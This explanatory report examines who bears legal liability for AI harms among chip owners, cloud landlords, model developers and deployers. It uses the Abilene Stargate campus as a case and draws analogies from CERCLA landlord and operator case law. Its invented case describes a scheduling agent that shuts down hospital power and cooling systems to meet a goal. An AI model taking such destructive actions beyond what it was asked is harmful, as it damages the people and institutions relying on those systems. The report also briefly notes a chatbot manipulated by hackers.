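# Who Is Legally Responsible for AI Harms: Compute Owners, Developers Who Rent Compute, and Deployers

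## Who owns, runs and uses the computers behind an AI system?

Legal responsibility for AI harms determines which companies must pay when an AI system injures people or damages property. Several companies are usually involved in one system. A compute owner owns the chips on which a model trains and runs. A developer trains the model and decides how to test and release it, often on rented computers, which makes it the compute owner's tenant. A deployer puts the model to a particular use, usually inside its own product, and a user gives that product tasks. US courts have dealt with a similar problem since the 1980s under hazardous-waste law, which divides clean-up costs among landowners, tenants and suppliers. Legislators in the United States and Europe have also written or proposed rules specifically for AI.

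Researchers call the organisations and people involved in producing and using AI the AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a network of organisations, in which one firm is upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work. Its automated searches started from 36 large model developers and found more than 13,000 public documents and links among about 9,700 organisations. The chain runs from chip designers and manufacturers to cloud companies, model developers, firms that build applications, and finally businesses and consumers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adds a middle layer of firms that label data, fine-tune other companies' models or monitor them, and that rarely deal directly with end users. A cloud company may also train models and sell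 applications, so knowing which firm was involved does not establish the capacity in which it acted.

### One campus in Texas

The data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, shows how many parties can be involved between the land and the user of an AI system. It is the flagship of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centres.

The site's landlord is Lancium, an energy and infrastructure company, and OpenAI owns none of the real estate, according to *OpenAI*, an entry in Baxtel's directory of data centres. Crusoe, which builds data centres, announced in 2024 that it would build one on Lancium's campus. To pay for it, Crusoe entered a $15 billion joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl, an asset manager, and with Primary Digital Infrastructure, an investment firm. Crusoe (2025) announced the second phase in May of that year, bringing the planned total to eight buildings.

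The venture rents those buildings to a cloud company, not to OpenAI. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), the law firm's notice on the deal, describes the whole campus as let on a long lease to one unnamed "Fortune 100 hyperscaler tenant", meaning a very large cloud company. A press report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler identifies the tenant as Oracle and the lease as 15 years. Citing people familiar with the matter, the same report said Oracle was buying about 400,000 Nvidia chips for the site and leasing the computing power to OpenAI.

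Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a profile last updated on 1 November 2026, likewise lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. Using satellite images, filings and company statements, the research group estimates that the campus has the computing power of about a million Nvidia H100 chips, with 824 megawatts for the computers and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. Oracle had confirmed six of the eight buildings by September; the last two are Epoch AI's estimate. Oracle is also the cloud provider. Crusoe (2025) announced in September 2025 that the first phase was live on Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, and a fact sheet from Oracle (2025) promised OpenAI the "world's largest supercluster" there. Oracle therefore rents the buildings, and OpenAI rents the computers that Oracle has put in them.

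According to *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026), the campus helps to build and run products like ChatGPT. When OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the public, it is both developer and deployer. If another business instead pays for access to an OpenAI model and builds its own product on it, that business is the deployer and its customers are the users.

Abilene is one pattern among several. On the neighbouring plot Crusoe is building for Microsoft, which will own the chips and probably use them too, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a campus from a SoftBank company (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Oracle has also begun to run chips that its customers own. Oracle (2026) told investors in June that most of its recent growth in large AI contracts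 came from deals in which the customer either prepaid for the chips or bought them and supplied them to Oracle. It valued the hardware in these deals at $75 billion. Oracle's cloud chief, Clay Magouyrk, said these customers still pay for data-centre design, the network, security, cloud operations and identity management, among other things, the Miami Herald reported. A rule that made the owner of the chips liable would cover Oracle at Abilene but not in a deal where the customer supplies the chips, although Oracle's daily work might be much the same in both.

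### Who can see the work, stop it or change the model

The public announcements about Abilene cover money, leases and electrical capacity, but not who may inspect or interrupt OpenAI's work. The powers listed in the table below are therefore inferred from what each party physically or technically holds. Contracts may narrow these powers or add to them.

| Layer | Party at Abilene | What it can see | What it can stop | Can it change the model? |
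|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Lancium | The site from outside, and perhaps its demand for power | Little, short of a dispute over the site | No |
| Building | Crusoe and its investors | Power draw, heat, people entering | A whole hall or building, through power or cooling | No |
| Chips and cloud | Oracle | Account details, usage, volume of traffic; content only if the technical set-up exposes it | Individual machines or the whole account | Not in any useful way, although the model sits on its hardware |
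| Developer | OpenAI | Training runs and tests, and the requests and answers it keeps | The model, one version of it, or one customer's access | Yes |
| Deployer | A business building on the model | Its own product's records | Its own product | Only around the edges: instructions, connected tools, and fine-tuning where the developer offers it |
| User | The deployer's customer | Its own task and the results | Its own task, if the product has a way to halt it | No |

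For much of this chain, companies with more power to stop the computing know less about what it is used for. Crusoe could cut power to a whole building but could hardly tell a medical chatbot from a weapons project by its electricity use. Oracle can stop work more selectively and knows somewhat more about it. The deployer may know exactly what its product is doing in a hospital or a bank, but it can switch off only that product.

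Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, reach a similar view of the upper layers from the side of regulation. Developers know their models' limits and known ways of failing, but not what customers will do with them. Deployers adapt the model for the setting where harm actually occurs, and are often smaller and less technically able than the developer. Users know their own business best and may never hear of a weakness that the developer found. Some of this ignorance comes from commercial secrecy. Some is harder to cure, because a firm may not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may appear only once two firms' components work together. The conclusion of Reed and colleagues is that no single party controls the chain from end to end, and that loading every duty onto one of them makes it answer for things it neither knew nor controlled. (Microsoft,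 a large compute owner, paid for the project behind the paper. The paper's argument is mostly about developers, deployers and users, and has little to say about data centres.)

The gap is wider with AI agents, which are systems that take a goal and then act on other systems to reach it. The user chooses what to achieve, which Reed and colleagues call goal autonomy, and the agent chooses how, which they call solution autonomy. Neither the person who set the goal nor the company that trained the model chose the specific step that caused the harm.

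### What 1,901 incidents record

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to classify the parties involved in AI incidents, which bears on how often these roles belong to separate companies in practice. The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and kept the 1,901 that involved a company with US securities filings both before and after the event, because they wanted to test whether companies had warned investors about that kind of harm.

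The codebook defines three roles to identify in each incident. The deployer used the system under its own authority. The provider developed the system and put it on the market or into service under its own name. The upstream provider supplied the component that failed or through which the harm occurred. These definitions follow the EU's AI Act, and each label applies one step away in the supply chain from where it is used elsewhere in this field. If a software firm builds a product on another company's model and sells it under its own brand, the firm is the provider, the model's developer is the upstream provider, and the business customer is the deployer.

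The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident from the database record and linked articles, with a supporting quotation for each label. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, relabelled a tenth of the incidents. Opus's agreement with a human coder on 100 incidents was 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. The two models agreed well on who the provider was (0.86 to 0.92 over three runs) and less well on who the deployer was (0.66 to 0.84). This is a warning for any law that depends on the deployer's identity, since press accounts of an accident often leave it unclear.

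The paper does not report how often the three positions belonged to different parties, and the arrangement varies across its examples. When hackers got Meta's support chatbot to give them access to Instagram accounts, Meta was both provider and deployer. When a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and sent Amazon workers to hospital, Amazon was the deployer, but the coders who classified the incident could not establish who had made the robot. A student who received a threatening message from Google's Gemini was using it privately, so that incident has a provider but no deployer.

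Two of the results come closer to an answer. The main analysis leaves out upstream providers, the listed companies that supplied a component but neither provided nor deployed the finished system. Including them adds 53 incidents, through companies such as Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The full number is probably much higher, because the sample excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which has more linked incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. The second result is that companies had already warned investors about the relevant kind of risk in 58% of incidents where they only provided the system, 38% where they both provided and deployed it, and 24% where they only deployed it. These rates don't measure how common each role is, but they suggest that firms using other companies' AI think about its failures less, or at least write about them less, than firms that sell it.

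The owner of the data centre plays little part in this. It would count as an upstream provider under the codebook only if its own component failed or carried the harm. Chips that work properly while the model running on them causes harm may not meet that test.

### The legal terms

Hopkins and colleagues group responses to AI harms into stopping, correcting, compensating for and preventing them. Liability law mostly provides compensation, but its defenders expect it to prevent some harms too, by making carelessness expensive.

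Negligence is the usual basis for a claim. The injured party must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and so caused the damage. Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for the second step in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is careless if it omits a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. For example, omitting a $10,000 safeguard that would have removed a 1% chance of a $2 million loss is negligent, because the expected loss is $20,000. Courts rarely have such precise numbers, especially for a new technology.

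Strict liability applies however careful the defendant was. A firm that blasts rock with explosives pays for the neighbour's cracked wall even if it took every precaution. Product liability covers makers and sellers of defective goods. A defect may lie in the manufacture of one item, in the design of the whole product line, or in a missing warning. US courts apply strict liability to manufacturing defects. For design and warning defects, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design or warning would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is close to a negligence test.

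Each of these claims requires causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct or defective product, and that the link between them is not too remote. In negligence, remoteness depends largely on whether the defendant could have foreseen that kind of harm. Foreseeability is the part of causation that autonomous systems complicate most. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system reaches its decisions.

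The remaining terms concern who pays when several parties are liable. Suppose two firms together cause a $10 million loss, and a court puts 80% of the fault on the first and 20% on the second. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the full $10 million from either firm. If the second firm pays it all, it can sue the first for $8 million in a claim called contribution. If the first firm is bankrupt, the second firm bears the shortfall instead of the victim. Indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's liability, usually in a contract signed before anything goes wrong. It moves the cost between companies without taking away the victim's claim, but it protects the company relying on it only to the extent that the company that made the promise can pay.

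### An invented case

Suppose a cloud company owns a cluster of AI chips and rents part of it to a developer. The developer has trained a general-purpose model and runs it on the rented chips. A deployer, a smaller software firm, pays for access to the model and builds a scheduling agent on it. The agent can read calendars, send messages and log in to other systems using credentials a customer gives it.

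One customer maintains equipment for several hundred hospitals. It tells the agent to fit a year's overdue maintenance into a single month. To make time for the work, the agent shuts down hospital systems during working hours, including some that regulate power and cooling. The shutdowns ruin scanners, laboratory machines and refrigerated medicines. No patients are harmed, but the property damage reaches $1.2 billion.

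Nobody at the four companies told the agent to shut anything down. The chips and the cloud service worked normally throughout. Of the four, only the maintenance company had a contract with the hospitals. Three questions remain open: what the developer's tests found before release, whether the deployer had altered the model, and what the cloud company's contract allowed it to inspect or suspend.

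## Who must pay to clean up hazardous waste?

The cloud company in the hypothetical case resembles a landlord because it owned the equipment, collected rent and had no part in the decision that caused the damage. US law has dealt with landlords in that position since 1980, under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA, or Superfund).

In the late 1970s, severe contamination came to light at Love Canal in New York and Times Beach in Missouri. Existing federal laws regulated sources of pollution, but none established who was responsible for contamination already in the ground. CERCLA authorised the federal government to clean up such sites and made the parties connected with them pay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025).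 The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the programme. Congress defined the liable parties broadly so that taxpayers, who had no part in the pollution, would pay as little as possible.

### The four liable classes

Section 107(a) of the act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, covers:

1. the present owner and operator of a facility;
2. anyone who owned or operated the facility when the disposal took place;
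3. anyone who arranged for the disposal or treatment of hazardous substances they owned or possessed (the arranger);
4. anyone who accepted the substances for transport and chose the site.

Suppose a paint maker hires a haulier to get rid of drums of used solvent. The haulier picks a dump that a waste company runs on a farmer's land, and the drums leak. The farmer is liable as owner, the waste company as operator, the paint maker as arranger and the haulier as transporter. If the paint maker had picked the dump, the haulier would not be liable as a transporter. If the farmer later sells the land to a housebuilder, the housebuilder becomes liable as the current owner, and the farmer remains liable as the owner at the time of disposal.

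An operator is, roughly, a company that manages the work connected with the pollution, while an owner only has to own the facility. The U.S. Code defines "facility" broadly to include buildings, equipment, pipes, vehicles and any area where a hazardous substance has "come to be located", but not consumer products in consumer use. It defines "hazardous substance" more narrowly, using lists drawn up under several environmental laws and excluding petroleum and natural gas.

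Someone who bought the land after the disposal and sold it before the clean-up generally falls outside both owner classes. However, an owner who learns of a release and then sells without telling the buyer is liable as if they still owned the land, and loses the third-party defence described below.

### What the government must prove

To recover its clean-up costs, the government has to show that the site is a facility, that a hazardous substance escaped from it or threatened to, that this led to the costs, and that the defendant belongs to one of the four classes. Its spending must also be "not inconsistent with" the national contingency plan, the federal rules for carrying out clean-ups. A private company that has cleaned up a site can also sue, but only for costs that were necessary and consistent with the plan.

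A company can be liable under CERCLA even if it was not careless. Congress took the law's standard of liability from the Clean Water Act, and courts have interpreted it as strict and as joint and several. They have also applied it to waste dumped before 1980, so a company can owe money for disposal that was lawful at the time.

The government also does not have to show that a present owner caused any contamination. In 1985 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that a present owner is liable "without regard to causation". The government can need almost as little proof against arrangers. *United States v. Monsanto*, a 1989 commentary, points out that in a case about a site on Bluff Road in South Carolina, the government offered no evidence that the manufacturers' own chemicals were still there when it spent money on the cleanup, yet the manufacturers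 lost. The Congressional Research Service notes that a company can escape joint and several liability by showing that its waste could not have contributed to the contamination, but the burden of proof is on the company, often decades after the waste left its site.

### How a landlord becomes liable for a tenant's waste

The Bluff Road case also involved two landlords, Oscar Seidenberg and Harvey Hutchinson, who leased the site to one company, COCC, and later took rent from another, SCRDI. Although they had no part in their tenants' waste business, the trial court held them jointly and severally liable, along with Monsanto and two other manufacturers, for $1,813,624 in clean-up costs. The Fourth Circuit upheld the result in *U.S. v. Monsanto Co* (1988).

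The land counted as a facility because hazardous waste had come to be located on it. The two men owned the land, waste had escaped, and the government had spent money on the cleanup. The owner classes do not require control over the waste, or even knowledge of it, so the men could avoid liability only through a defence. The law excuses an owner when a third party was solely to blame, unless that party's act was connected with a contract between them. The landlords conceded that they had signed a lease and accepted rent, and the Fourth Circuit concluded that they could meet the defence's requirements "under no view of the evidence".

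A federal court in New Mexico had already ruled the same way on a landlord's liability and on the lease, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Argent Corp* (1984). A later decision, summarised by the Environmental Law Reporter (1992), went further and held that an absentee landlord could be liable even if the landlord could not influence what the tenants did with their waste.

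The Second Circuit's *Commander Oil Corp. v. Barlo Equipment Corp* (2000) cites a Senate committee report on the bill to explain why someone who controlled nothing should have to pay. The committee relied partly on *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an 1868 English case about strict liability for dangerous activities. On that view, a party that goes into a business for its own benefit should pay for the harm the business does to others, and a landlord benefits through the rent. A landlord can also raise the rent to reflect the risk. The argument about raising the rent is good for a fuel company leasing to a solvent recycler, but much weaker for an owner who charged ordinary warehouse rent and had no idea what would end up in the warehouse.

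Section 107(e) lets a landlord obtain an indemnity from the tenant by contract, but the landlord remains liable to the government.

### The ways out

CERCLA excuses a defendant who proves that, more likely than not, the sole cause of the release was an act of God, an act of war or the act of a third party. Owners usually try the third-party defence. The third party must not be the defendant's employee or agent, and its act must not have occurred "in connection with a contractual relationship", direct or indirect, with the defendant, though certain rail-freight contracts are exempt. The defendant must also have taken due care with the substance and taken precautions against what the third party could foreseeably do. A landlord may therefore have a defence if strangers illegally dump waste on the land.

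The contractual exclusion is an obstacle for a landlord whose tenant dumps waste, because the statute expressly defines a contractual relationship to include leases. Courts have disagreed about whether the exclusion always defeats the landlord's defense. Because the exclusion uses the words "in connection with", a landlord can argue that it doesn't apply when the tenant's dumping had nothing to do with the lease.

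A buyer has a similar problem, since a deed also counts as a contractual relationship and the seller may have been the polluter. The innocent landowner defence protects buyers who acquired the property after the disposal and neither knew nor had reason to know of it. Before the purchase, the buyer must have made "all appropriate inquiries", which include an environmental professional's report, interviews with past owners and occupants, a search of old records and a visual inspection. A suspiciously low price counts against the buyer. After the purchase, the owner must take reasonable steps to stop any continuing release and limit exposure, and must cooperate with the clean-up. People who inherit contaminated land, and governments that acquire it involuntarily, can also qualify.

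This defence had an awkward effect on the market, because a careful buyer who found contamination lost the protection by finding it. In 2002 Congress added the bona fide prospective purchaser defence, for people who buy knowing that the land is contaminated. EPA (2019) describes it as protection from liability as an owner or operator for property acquired after 11 January 2002. The buyer has to prove that:

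- all disposal took place before the purchase;
- it made all appropriate inquiries;
- it gave any legally required notices about the substances;
- it took reasonable steps to stop releases and limit exposure;
- it gave clean-up teams cooperation and access;
- it respected restrictions on the use of the land;
- it answered official requests for information;
- it has no disqualifying link to a liable party, such as a family tie or a corporate affiliation.

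The definition of a bona fide prospective purchaser originally covered "a person (or a tenant of a person)" who acquired ownership (quoted in EPA 2012), which left it unclear whether a tenant was protected if its landlord did not qualify. Congress rewrote the definition in 2018 to protect tenants in three situations. First, a tenant is protected if its landlord is a bona fide prospective purchaser. Second, a tenant stays protected if its landlord qualified when the lease began but later lost that status for reasons unrelated to the tenant, as long as the tenant meets all the conditions except the inquiries. Third, a tenant is protected if it meets all eight conditions itself, whatever its landlord's status. In each case, the tenant must have acquired the lease after 11 January 2002 and must show that the lease was not designed to avoid liability.

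Other amendments exempted smaller groups from liability. Lenders that hold a site only as security and do not help manage it are not considered owners or operators. Arrangers and transporters that contributed less than 110 gallons of liquid or 200 pounds of solid material before April 2001 are usually exempt at sites on the National Priorities List.

The purchaser defence and the innocent landowner defence both apply only if the waste was disposed of before the owner acquired the site, so neither helps an owner whose tenant pollutes during the lease. Somewhat oddly, this means a company that unknowingly lets a clean site to a polluter is probably liable, even though one that knowingly buys a contaminated site can avoid liability.

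### When a tenant counts as an owner

EPA's *Bona Fide Prospective Purchasers* explains that signing a lease does not by itself make a tenant liable as an owner or operator. A tenant that does the polluting is usually an operator. Liability is harder to determine when a tenant sublets to the polluter, as Barlo Equipment did.

Commander Oil owned two adjoining lots in Uniondale, New York. It leased one to Barlo, which dealt in petroleum-handling equipment, and in 1969 it leased the other to Pasley, which repackaged and reclaimed solvents. In 1972, to simplify its paperwork, Commander leased both lots to Barlo, which sublet the second to Pasley. County officials found contamination on Pasley's lot in 1981, and in 1987 the EPA ordered Commander to investigate it. Commander sued Barlo and Pasley in 1990 for a share of its costs, and in 1996 it agreed with the government to clean up the site.

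The trial judge found Pasley responsible for all of the contamination but unable to pay, which left Commander and Barlo to cover the costs. The judge held that Barlo's authority and control over the lot made it an owner, and ordered it to pay 25% of Commander's costs, or $802,915, and 25% of any future costs. Other district courts had also treated a tenant with enough control over a site as its owner.

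The Second Circuit reversed. Congress had made owners and operators separate classes, it reasoned, and if control over a site were enough for ownership, almost every operator would be an owner too. It looked instead at what rights the tenant held against its own landlord. It named five factors that could make a tenant an owner in all but name:

- a long lease under which the landlord has no say in how the tenant uses the property;
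- no right for the landlord to end the lease early;
- a right for the tenant to sublet without telling the landlord;
- responsibility for all taxes, insurance, operating and maintenance costs;
- responsibility for all repairs, including structural ones.

Barlo fell far short of this. Its lease ran for five years with one option to renew, and it needed written consent to sublet or alter the property. Commander kept three oil tanks on the lot, had a right of entry, and was responsible for structural repairs. Barlo insured the property and paid for other repairs and any tax increases, but that was not enough. The court also thought it unfair to surprise tenants with this liability. Buyers usually commission an environmental assessment before they commit, whereas tenants mostly check that the premises suit their business.

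The court thought a tenant with a 99-year lease would probably be an owner. It thought the same might be true of a company that sells its land and leases it back while keeping most of an owner's rights, or a tenant that exploits the land beyond what its lease allows. *NY Lessees Are Not Liable Under CERCLA As Owners* (Law360, 2014) reports that twenty years was not enough to make a tenant an owner in a later case, *Next Millennium Realty v. Adchem*, where the landlord kept most of the traditional rights of ownership. The Second Circuit refused to overturn *Commander Oil* on appeal, Mealey's (2017) reported. Oracle's lease on the Abilene buildings reportedly runs for 15 years, though under this test the length of a lease matters less than the rights it gives the tenant. *Commander Oil* binds federal courts only in the Second Circuit's three states.

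### Permits before the waste arrives

CERCLA determines who pays for cleanup after contamination has occurred, while the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 (RCRA) regulates hazardous waste in advance. A company generally needs a permit before it starts building a facility to treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste. If one party owns the facility and another runs it, the Code of Federal Regulations' *General application requirements* require the operator to obtain the permit and the owner to also sign the application.

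In *Hazardous Waste Management System* (1982), EPA gave three reasons for the second signature. Only an owner can carry out some duties, such as recording in the title that the land has held waste. The signature also ensures that the owner knows what is happening on its property and knows that EPA considers it jointly and severally responsible for compliance. It also gives EPA evidence for enforcement, since an owner who has signed can hardly deny knowing about the waste. EPA believed that the permit bound the owner even without a signature, so the signature's value lay in providing notice and proof, neither of which was necessary for the Bluff Road landlords to be liable.

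The rule caused problems. Operators could not always find the owner, particularly where a consortium held the land or the original parties to a 99-year lease were long gone, and some owners refused to sign. The federal departments of agriculture and the interior, which together managed about 540 million acres, objected that they had to review every application in detail after approving the use of the land. In 1982 EPA proposed to let officials waive the signature if the operator had identified the owner, notified it by certified mail and could ensure compliance by itself. It also proposed a less demanding certificate for owners who were not operators.

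The waiver was never adopted, and the general rule still requires both the owner and the operator to sign. But for remedial action plans, which are permits for handling waste from clean-ups, the owner may use a lighter alternative certification if the operator makes the full one, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Who must sign the application and any required reports for a RAP* (1998).

### What CERCLA does not cover

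CERCLA makes liable parties pay for a limited set of losses. Governments and private parties can recover clean-up costs, and the government can recover the cost of official health studies. The act uses "damages" to mean only injury to natural resources, such as rivers, groundwater and wildlife, that belong to the public or are under the control of a government or tribe. Only governments and tribes can claim these damages, and they must spend the money on restoring or replacing what was lost. For an ordinary facility, the U.S. Code caps damages at $50 million on top of clean-up costs, but the cap does not apply if, for example, the liable party's wilful misconduct caused the release.

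People harmed by hazardous waste cannot use CERCLA to recover medical bills, lost wages or the lost value of their homes. They have to sue under other law, usually state claims such as negligence or nuisance, where they may have to prove fault and causation, which the government does not have to prove under CERCLA. If a liability rule for AI copied CERCLA's list of recoverable losses, the hospitals in the invented case could recover nothing for their ruined scanners and medicines.

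## How much control makes a company an operator?

A landlord is liable under CERCLA because it owns the land, but many companies connected with a polluted site own none of it. A parent company may own only shares in the business that ran the plant, a tenant may rent the building next door, and a customer may buy everything the plant makes. To hold such a company liable, the government often has to show that the company operated the facility. The statute defines an operator only as any person "operating" the facility, so judges have had to decide what counts as operating.

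### The Muskegon plant

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). Ott Chemical Company began making chemicals near Muskegon, Michigan, in 1957, and its dumping, some of it deliberate, polluted the soil and groundwater. In 1965 CPC International, which later took the name Bestfoods, set up a wholly owned subsidiary to buy the business. The subsidiary took the Ott name and continued making chemicals and polluting. CPC kept the founder, Arnold Ott, and his managers on as officers and gave several of them positions at CPC as well.

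CPC sold the subsidiary to Story Chemical in 1972, and Story went bankrupt in 1977. State officials then found thousands of leaking drums on the land, some of them exploding. Aerojet-General bought the plant through a subsidiary, and chemical production continued there until 1986. The EPA planned a clean-up costing tens of millions of dollars, and in 1989 the federal government sued to recover some of the money. Both Ott companies were defunct by then, and Arnold Ott settled just before the trial. That left Aerojet, its subsidiaries and CPC as defendants.

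The trial judge held CPC liable in 1991, after asking whether it had actually controlled the business of its subsidiary, Ott. CPC had chosen Ott's board and filled senior posts with its own officials, and a CPC employee had played a large part in Ott's environmental policy. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this reasoning by 7 votes to 6. The majority thought a parent could be an operator only if it ran the plant in place of its subsidiary, or alongside it as in a joint venture. Otherwise, the government would have to pierce the corporate veil to hold the parent liable.

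The Supreme Court unanimously found errors in both approaches. The trial judge had examined the wrong relationship, and the Sixth Circuit had defined "operator" too narrowly.

### Direct liability and the corporate veil

A parent company, like any other shareholder, does not normally pay its subsidiary's debts. Courts make an exception when someone has misused the corporate form, most notably to commit fraud. They "pierce the veil" and make the parent pay for what the subsidiary did. The Supreme Court held that CERCLA had not changed this rule. The Sixth Circuit had already declined to pierce the veil between CPC and Ott because the two companies had kept separate identities and CPC had not used Ott for fraud, and nobody challenged that finding.

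Direct liability holds a parent company responsible for its own acts. Justice David Souter wrote in the opinion that anyone who operates a polluting facility is liable, even "a saboteur who sneaks into the facility at night". It doesn't matter whether the operator also owns shares in the company that owns the plant. The trial judge had asked how far CPC controlled Ott, but should have asked how far CPC ran the plant.

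A parent company controls its subsidiary without operating the subsidiary's plant if it appoints all the directors, approves the budget and replaces the president every year, but leaves the plant to the plant manager. A parent that sends an engineer every morning to decide which lagoon will take the waste is an operator, even if it keeps its accounts and officers so strictly separate from the subsidiary's that a court would have no reason to pierce the corporate veil.

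The Court then said that an operator must "manage, direct, or conduct operations specifically related to pollution", which means operations to do with the leakage or disposal of hazardous waste, or decisions about complying with environmental regulations. Under this definition, a company can become an operator by taking charge of the cleanup. The Third Circuit's *PPG Industries Inc. v. United States of America* (2020) describes an earlier New Jersey case, *Litgo*, in which the buyer of a contaminated site argued that it could not be a current operator because nothing it did had caused further contamination. The buyer lost because it had the authority to decide how the site would comply with environmental rules, and it had hired consultants to test and clean up the land and overseen their work.

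Courts generally presume that directors and officers who serve both a parent and its subsidiary are wearing their "subsidiary hats" when they act for the subsidiary, but the trial judge had ignored this presumption. It is strongest when the act is normal corporate behaviour, and weakest when the act plainly hurts the subsidiary and helps the parent. Arnold Ott's positions at both companies therefore proved very little by themselves.

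At the Supreme Court hearing, one justice remarked that the line between controlling a company and controlling its plant was "much easier said than applied". When a company has only one plant, almost any instruction to the company is an instruction about the plant. Lois Schiffer, who argued the government's case, told the Court that the Muskegon plant was Ott's only activity for three of the seven years in question.

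### The parent's environmental director

The presumption didn't apply to G.R.D. Williams, CPC's director of governmental and environmental affairs. He held no post at Ott, so whatever he did at the plant he did for CPC. The trial judge had found that Williams was heavily involved in Ott's environmental business and issued directives about how Ott should answer regulators. Schiffer told the justices that Williams had instructed Ott's officials to limit their cooperation with state and federal regulators over waste.

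The Supreme Court did not decide whether this made CPC an operator. A parent may monitor its subsidiary's performance, supervise its finances and capital spending, and set general policies, because investors ordinarily do these things. The test for a parent's agent is whether his actions toward the plant were, in degree and detail, "eccentric under accepted norms of parental oversight". The Court sent the case back because the trial judge had given few details about Williams and the parties disagreed about how much he had done.

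*U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2002) reports that when the trial court considered the case a second time, in 2001, it found that CPC was not an operator. Williams had asked Ott to keep him informed about pollution problems, copy him into its letters and let him review its answers to an environmental survey. He had also advised Ott to put off spending on pollution control and not to tell regulators about one expensive treatment option. However, he never visited the plant and attended only one meeting with state regulators. Ott ignored much of what he said. It did not hide treatment options or try to delay the spending, and it answered requests for information without consulting CPC first. The court concluded that Williams had no control over the plant or its waste, and that his involvement was normal for a parent company.

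It isn't clear how the court would have ruled if Ott had followed the bad advice. The court relied partly on what Williams asked for, which it thought consistent with general policy-making, and partly on the fact that he had no power over the plant.

The government also argued that CPC operated parts of the plant whenever Ott made chemicals that CPC had developed. Ott followed CPC's detailed specifications, sometimes changed its processes to meet them, and once had a CPC employee advise its workers on pressure and temperature. The court compared this to custom manufacturing. Ott's own employees ran the process, its managers authorised production, and it charged CPC market rates.

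In *United States v. Kayser-Roth*, which Cannon and Michaels contrast with these rulings, the court found that the parent was an operator. One of the parent's officers, who held no post at the subsidiary, directed cost studies, considered ways to deal with wastewater and played a central role in decisions about compliance, including the settlement of EPA claims. He also decided to use the chemical that caused the contamination. There is a wide range of possible involvement between Williams's and this officer's. Cannon and Michaels found that no single factor had been decisive in the cases after *Bestfoods*, and that courts mostly examined each of a parent's activities separately. The cases therefore give little guidance on when many small interventions add up to control. Economists have since studied whether the ruling affected pollution at subsidiaries' plants.

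### Authority that nobody used

Williams at least did something. Courts have disagreed more about companies that had the power to intervene at a site and left it alone.

The Fourth Circuit's *Nurad, Incorporated v. William E. Hooper & Sons Company* (1992) concerned a former textile works in Baltimore. The Hooper company had installed underground tanks there for mineral spirits, which it used to coat fabric. It stopped using the tanks in 1962, left the spirits in them and sold the property in 1963. Later owners rented parts of the buildings to small businesses, none of which used the tanks. Nurad, an antenna maker, then bought part of the site. In 1987 the state told Nurad to remove the tanks or fill them in, and it spent about $226,000 on the work. It then sued the former owners and tenants.

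Nurad argued that the trial judge had wrongly required proof that the tenants had exercised control. The Fourth Circuit said the judge had not required this. It held that the correct test was whether a tenant had authority to control the facility, even if the tenant never used that authority. The court wanted the test to cover parties that could have stopped the damage but chose not to. A tenant's actions were evidence of its authority, but not a separate requirement.

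The tenants won even under this broad test, because of their leases. Allstates Moving & Storage rented the first floor of one building as an office and furniture warehouse, with the use of a lavatory, some parking, a railway siding and the driveways to it. Its later leases covered more buildings, but no lease mentioned the tanks. When the Hooper company, by then a tenant itself, wanted to use one of the tanks in 1966, the landlord required a separate lease. The judges thought the other tenants might have been trespassing if they had tried to take charge of the tanks.

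The outcome also depended on how the court defined the facility. Nurad wanted it to be the whole site, since each tenant controlled some part of the site. The Fourth Circuit limited it to the tanks and the ground around them, the only place where the hazardous substance was located. Under Nurad's definition, a tenant with a furniture warehouse could have been an operator of tanks it had no right to control.

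Job titles were not decisive either. Two sons of the Hooper company's president had been vice presidents since the early 1960s, but their father made all the decisions, and the court held that they lacked the necessary authority.

Most federal appeals courts required more than authority over a facility. In *East Bay Municipal Utility District v. United States Department of Commerce* (1998), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the other circuits' decisions, found that the dominant test was actual control, and treated *Nurad* as the exception. Under the actual control test, an operator is someone actively involved in running the facility, usually as a day-to-day manager.

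The East Bay case arose from Penn Mine in northern California. A water utility that owned part of the site faced the clean-up costs and wanted the federal government to share them. During the Second World War, the government had wanted the mine's zinc for armaments, so it lent money to reopen the mine and paid premium prices for the zinc. It also regulated miners' hours and their freedom to change jobs, and it could seize plants that refused to supply goods. Its contract allowed it to inspect the mine and audit the mining company's books.

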